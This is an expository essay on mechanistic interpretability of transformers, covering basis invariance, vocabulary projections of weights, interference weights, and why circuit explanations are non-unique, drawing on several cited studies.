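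The two tables together describe patterns of three tokens. For example, a head may attend from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep", and then raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". This helps predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but the head must also raise the logits of the wrong endings in "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because the second table depends only on the token the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors by reading the tables, and no choice of basis would remove them.

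Even in these tables, only the differences between entries in the same row affect the predictions. Adding a number to a whole row of the attention table doesn't change the softmax output. The same is true of the output table, where adding a vector to every column of W_U shifts each row by a constant.

This affects one of the paper's own statistics. To find heads that copy tokens, Elhage and colleagues looked for output tables with mostly positive eigenvalues, and concluded that 10 of 12 heads in one model were copying. Suppose that a vocabulary has two tokens and the table is the identity, so each token raises its own logit by 1 and both eigenvalues are 1. If W_E and the value-output product are also the identity, adding the vector (−3, 0) to both columns of W_U changes the table to

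```
| -2  -3 |
|  0   1 |
```

Each token still favours itself by 1, and every prediction stays the same, but the eigenvalues are now −2 and 1. A standard theorem of control theory shows that, with generic weights, this kind of change can give one head any nonzero eigenvalues. Subtracting the mean from each row before computing the eigenvalues makes the statistic invariant. The original conclusion is probably still right, because inspecting the largest entries led to the same conclusion.

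### Weights in vocabulary terms

Dar, Geva and colleagues extended this way of reading to all the weight matrices of larger models, mainly GPT-2 medium, in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022). They multiplied each matrix by the embedding and listed the tokens, or pairs of tokens, with the largest entries. Some of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads had pairs that concerned geography, gender or spelling. When they fine-tuned a smaller GPT-2 on film reviews, the changes in many of its weights corresponded to words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence".

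Their derivation requires an inverse of the embedding matrix, but in practice they use its transpose, which gives more representative lists of top tokens. With tied embeddings, the transpose gives exactly the path products that run straight from the embeddings, apart from normalisation, although they describe it as an approximation.

Leaving out normalisation is more serious. The gains change a vector's direction as well as its length, although Dar and colleagues justify the omission by saying that normalisation changes only the length. Two equivalent models with different gains would therefore give different lists. Folding the gains into the weights first would fix this.

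They also split each head into "subheads", pairing column j of W_V with row j of W_O, and interpret each pair separately. This reading fails the test too, and folding can't fix it. An invertible B can mix the columns of W_V and the rows of W_O without changing the head's output, so the individual subheads are arbitrary. Only their sum, the value-output product, stays the same.

The vocabulary also lets us compare models whose residual streams use different bases. Dar and colleagues took two BERT models trained from different seeds, projected their weights onto the vocabulary, and measured the correlations between layers. Layers with the same index tended to match. Without the projection, the matches looked random, as we would expect if each seed has its own stream coordinates.

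In a harder test, hidden vectors from GPT-2 medium were translated with the two models' embedding matrices and then passed to the last three layers of a smaller GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In 3 of 11 attempts, the combined classifier reached about 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The other eight did not do significantly better than guessing. A shared vocabulary thus aligns the models somewhat, but far from completely.

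One reason may be that later layers mostly use the output of earlier layers. Projecting a neuron in layer 20 onto the embeddings covers only the path that skips the first 19 layers.

### Where the tokens get their names

We can read the rows and columns of a path product only because W_E and W_U connect them to a list of tokens. Let Π be a matrix that reorders the vocabulary. If we replace W_E with ΠW_E and W_U with W_UΠᵀ, and reorder the tokenizer's list in the same way, the model makes the same predictions for every text, and the matrices between W_E and W_U do not change.

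If we swap only "cat" and "Tuesday" in W_E and W_U and leave the tokenizer alone, the new model treats "cat" exactly as the old one treated "Tuesday". The two models make different predictions, but their attention layers, MLPs and gains are identical, so a calculation on these interior weights alone cannot show that a neuron responds to animals or that a head moves the names of cities. Those labels have to come from the embedding, the unembedding, or texts run through the model.

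We can read some facts from the weights without any labels. Reordering the vocabulary turns a head's output table T into ΠTΠᵀ, which can reorder the diagonal entries but keeps them on the diagonal. We can therefore tell whether a head copies tokens without knowing their names, though we need the names to tell which tokens it copies. In rotary models, we can also read distances between tokens without labels, because the program inserts a known rotation inside each head.

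Someone who has W_E and W_U but not the tokenizer's list could still try to guess the labels, much as a codebreaker solves a substitution cipher. They could compare the direct path W_E W_U, which contains information about which tokens tend to follow which, with the statistics of English. That would use knowledge of English as well as the weights.

### Large weights with no useful effect

A large entry may not matter, even if it is labelled and invariant. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined this at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a stream of width 256, four attention heads, 4,096 tokens and no normalisation. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer of 4,096 features trained to imitate the MLP while keeping few features active. Then they multiplied out every virtual weight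 between tokens, positions, features and output logits.

| Virtual weights | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Tokens and positions to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Attention logits in four heads | 4 × 5,120² | 104,857,600 |
| Through the heads to logits | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
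| Through the heads to features | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Total | | 331,350,016 |

Here 5,120 is the number of tokens plus the 1,024 positions. The three kinds that involve features make up over a third of the total. They also depend on how the transcoder was trained, so they describe the transformer less directly than the others.

The model's 4,096 by 4,096 table from tokens to logits has 16.8 million entries, but its rank is at most 256, so it has only about two million free numbers. The entries therefore can't all be set independently, and making one useful changes others as a side effect.

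For example, in the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the token "E" follows the token "IN". But in the direct path, the largest weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. No known function-preserving change would alter which token has the largest weight. The weight to "utions" has little effect because the contributions of other paths outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues measure two things about each weight:

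- Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without it. They compute half the variance of its contributions to the logits, weighting each token by its predicted probability, and average this over about 537 million tokens of text. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't affect the variance.
- Its helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove it. A negative value means that the weight makes predictions worse.

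The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second.

The largest weights can be informative, as they were for a feature that responds to Chinese text. In other cases, two large weights cancel. One feature that responds to line breaks in code seemed at first to depend on position, because its largest positive inputs came from position vectors. But the attention path supplied almost exactly the opposite inputs, so their sum varied little.

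Many virtual weights have almost no effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 70% raised it by about 0.01 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 1%. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. But Turner and colleagues didn't arrive at a small, readable model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require about 2.4% of all virtual weights, or eight million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original transformer.

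These figures come from one very small model, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. They also depend on using tokens and features as the units. The "IN" example is the strongest evidence that an invariant weight can be large and useless, because it doesn't depend on the transcoder or on any choice of basis.

### Equal behaviour with different mechanisms

When we change the basis of a head, the head computes the same thing in different coordinates. Two models can also agree because they reach the same answers in different ways. Here are two MLPs with two ReLU neurons each, which take two inputs, a and b:

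- The first computes ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).
- The second computes ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

| a, b | Neurons in the first | Neurons in the second | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The first counts the ones and corrects the total if there are two. The second has a neuron for each way the inputs can differ. No reordering, rescaling or sign flip turns one network into the other, and their outputs differ on other inputs, such as (0.5, 0.5), where the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

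Suppose the MLP only ever receives these four vectors as input. Two transformers that differ only in this layer then give identical predictions on every text, but removing the second neuron makes the first model wrong about (1, 1) and the second wrong about (0, 1). Under mild conditions, models with identical predictions have the same final hidden vectors up to a linear map, but they can compute those vectors differently.

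This example works because so few vectors reach the layer. In a large model with generic weights, the known changes may well be the only ones that keep every prediction the same, though no one has proved this for whole models. Interpretability researchers usually have much weaker evidence that two models match, such as equal accuracy on one task.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

A single set of weights can also have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They then listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and ran each one alone. Eighty-five circuits had perfect accuracy. For each of these, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label the neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations.

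They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing those neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates.

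These networks have only two inputs, so a circuit can pass by getting four cases right, with some noise added, even if it doesn't reproduce the network's exact outputs. The counts therefore show how weak the usual criteria are, but they don't show that the network itself computes XOR in thousands of ways. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, including a causal reason for excluding each component that is left out, though they also consider whether a unique explanation is necessary.

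Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in real language models. Each prompt contains five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, after which the model has to predict the target. They varied how common the tokens were across sets of prompts, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their algorithm removes a connection between components if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the prediction.

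Circuits for rare and common tokens differed only slightly more than circuits from repeated extractions with tokens of similar frequency, so the difference is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common tokens separately. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of connections appeared in all three extractions. The circuits were still interchangeable, with accuracy on another extraction's test prompts 0.990 to 1.017 times their accuracy on their own.

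In the four larger models, the connections found for at least three of the five sets of prompts recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Connections found for only one set helped almost as much on the other sets as on that one.

A common way of testing circuits hides these differences because it keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the algorithm removed. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the connections shared by all five sets by 85 percentage points.

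To check that their method could detect real differences, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed, by removing components, that the models used different parts for each rule. The method found different circuits that did different things. The method could still miss differences between token positions or between features inside a component. The circuits are also far from functionally equivalent to the full model, with an average KL divergence of 0.21 to 0.71 from its predictions.

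Finding different circuits in two transformers is therefore weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. Equal accuracy is also weak evidence that they share a mechanism, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows with transformers whose algorithms are known. The task is to decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 had accuracy above 96%.

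Researchers compared the models' algorithms without interpreting them. They made variants of each model that should keep its algorithm, for example by changing components outside its circuit. They then tested whether a model's hidden vectors were easier to map linearly onto those of its own variants than onto those of another model. Two models score 1 if there is no difference and 0 if a model is always closer to its own variants. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

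They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found different circuits for this task in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Because the comparison allows linear maps, a change of basis in the stream alone wouldn't produce this gap. However, the method uses the published circuits to determine which components can be changed, so a component wrongly left out of a circuit could distort the scores.
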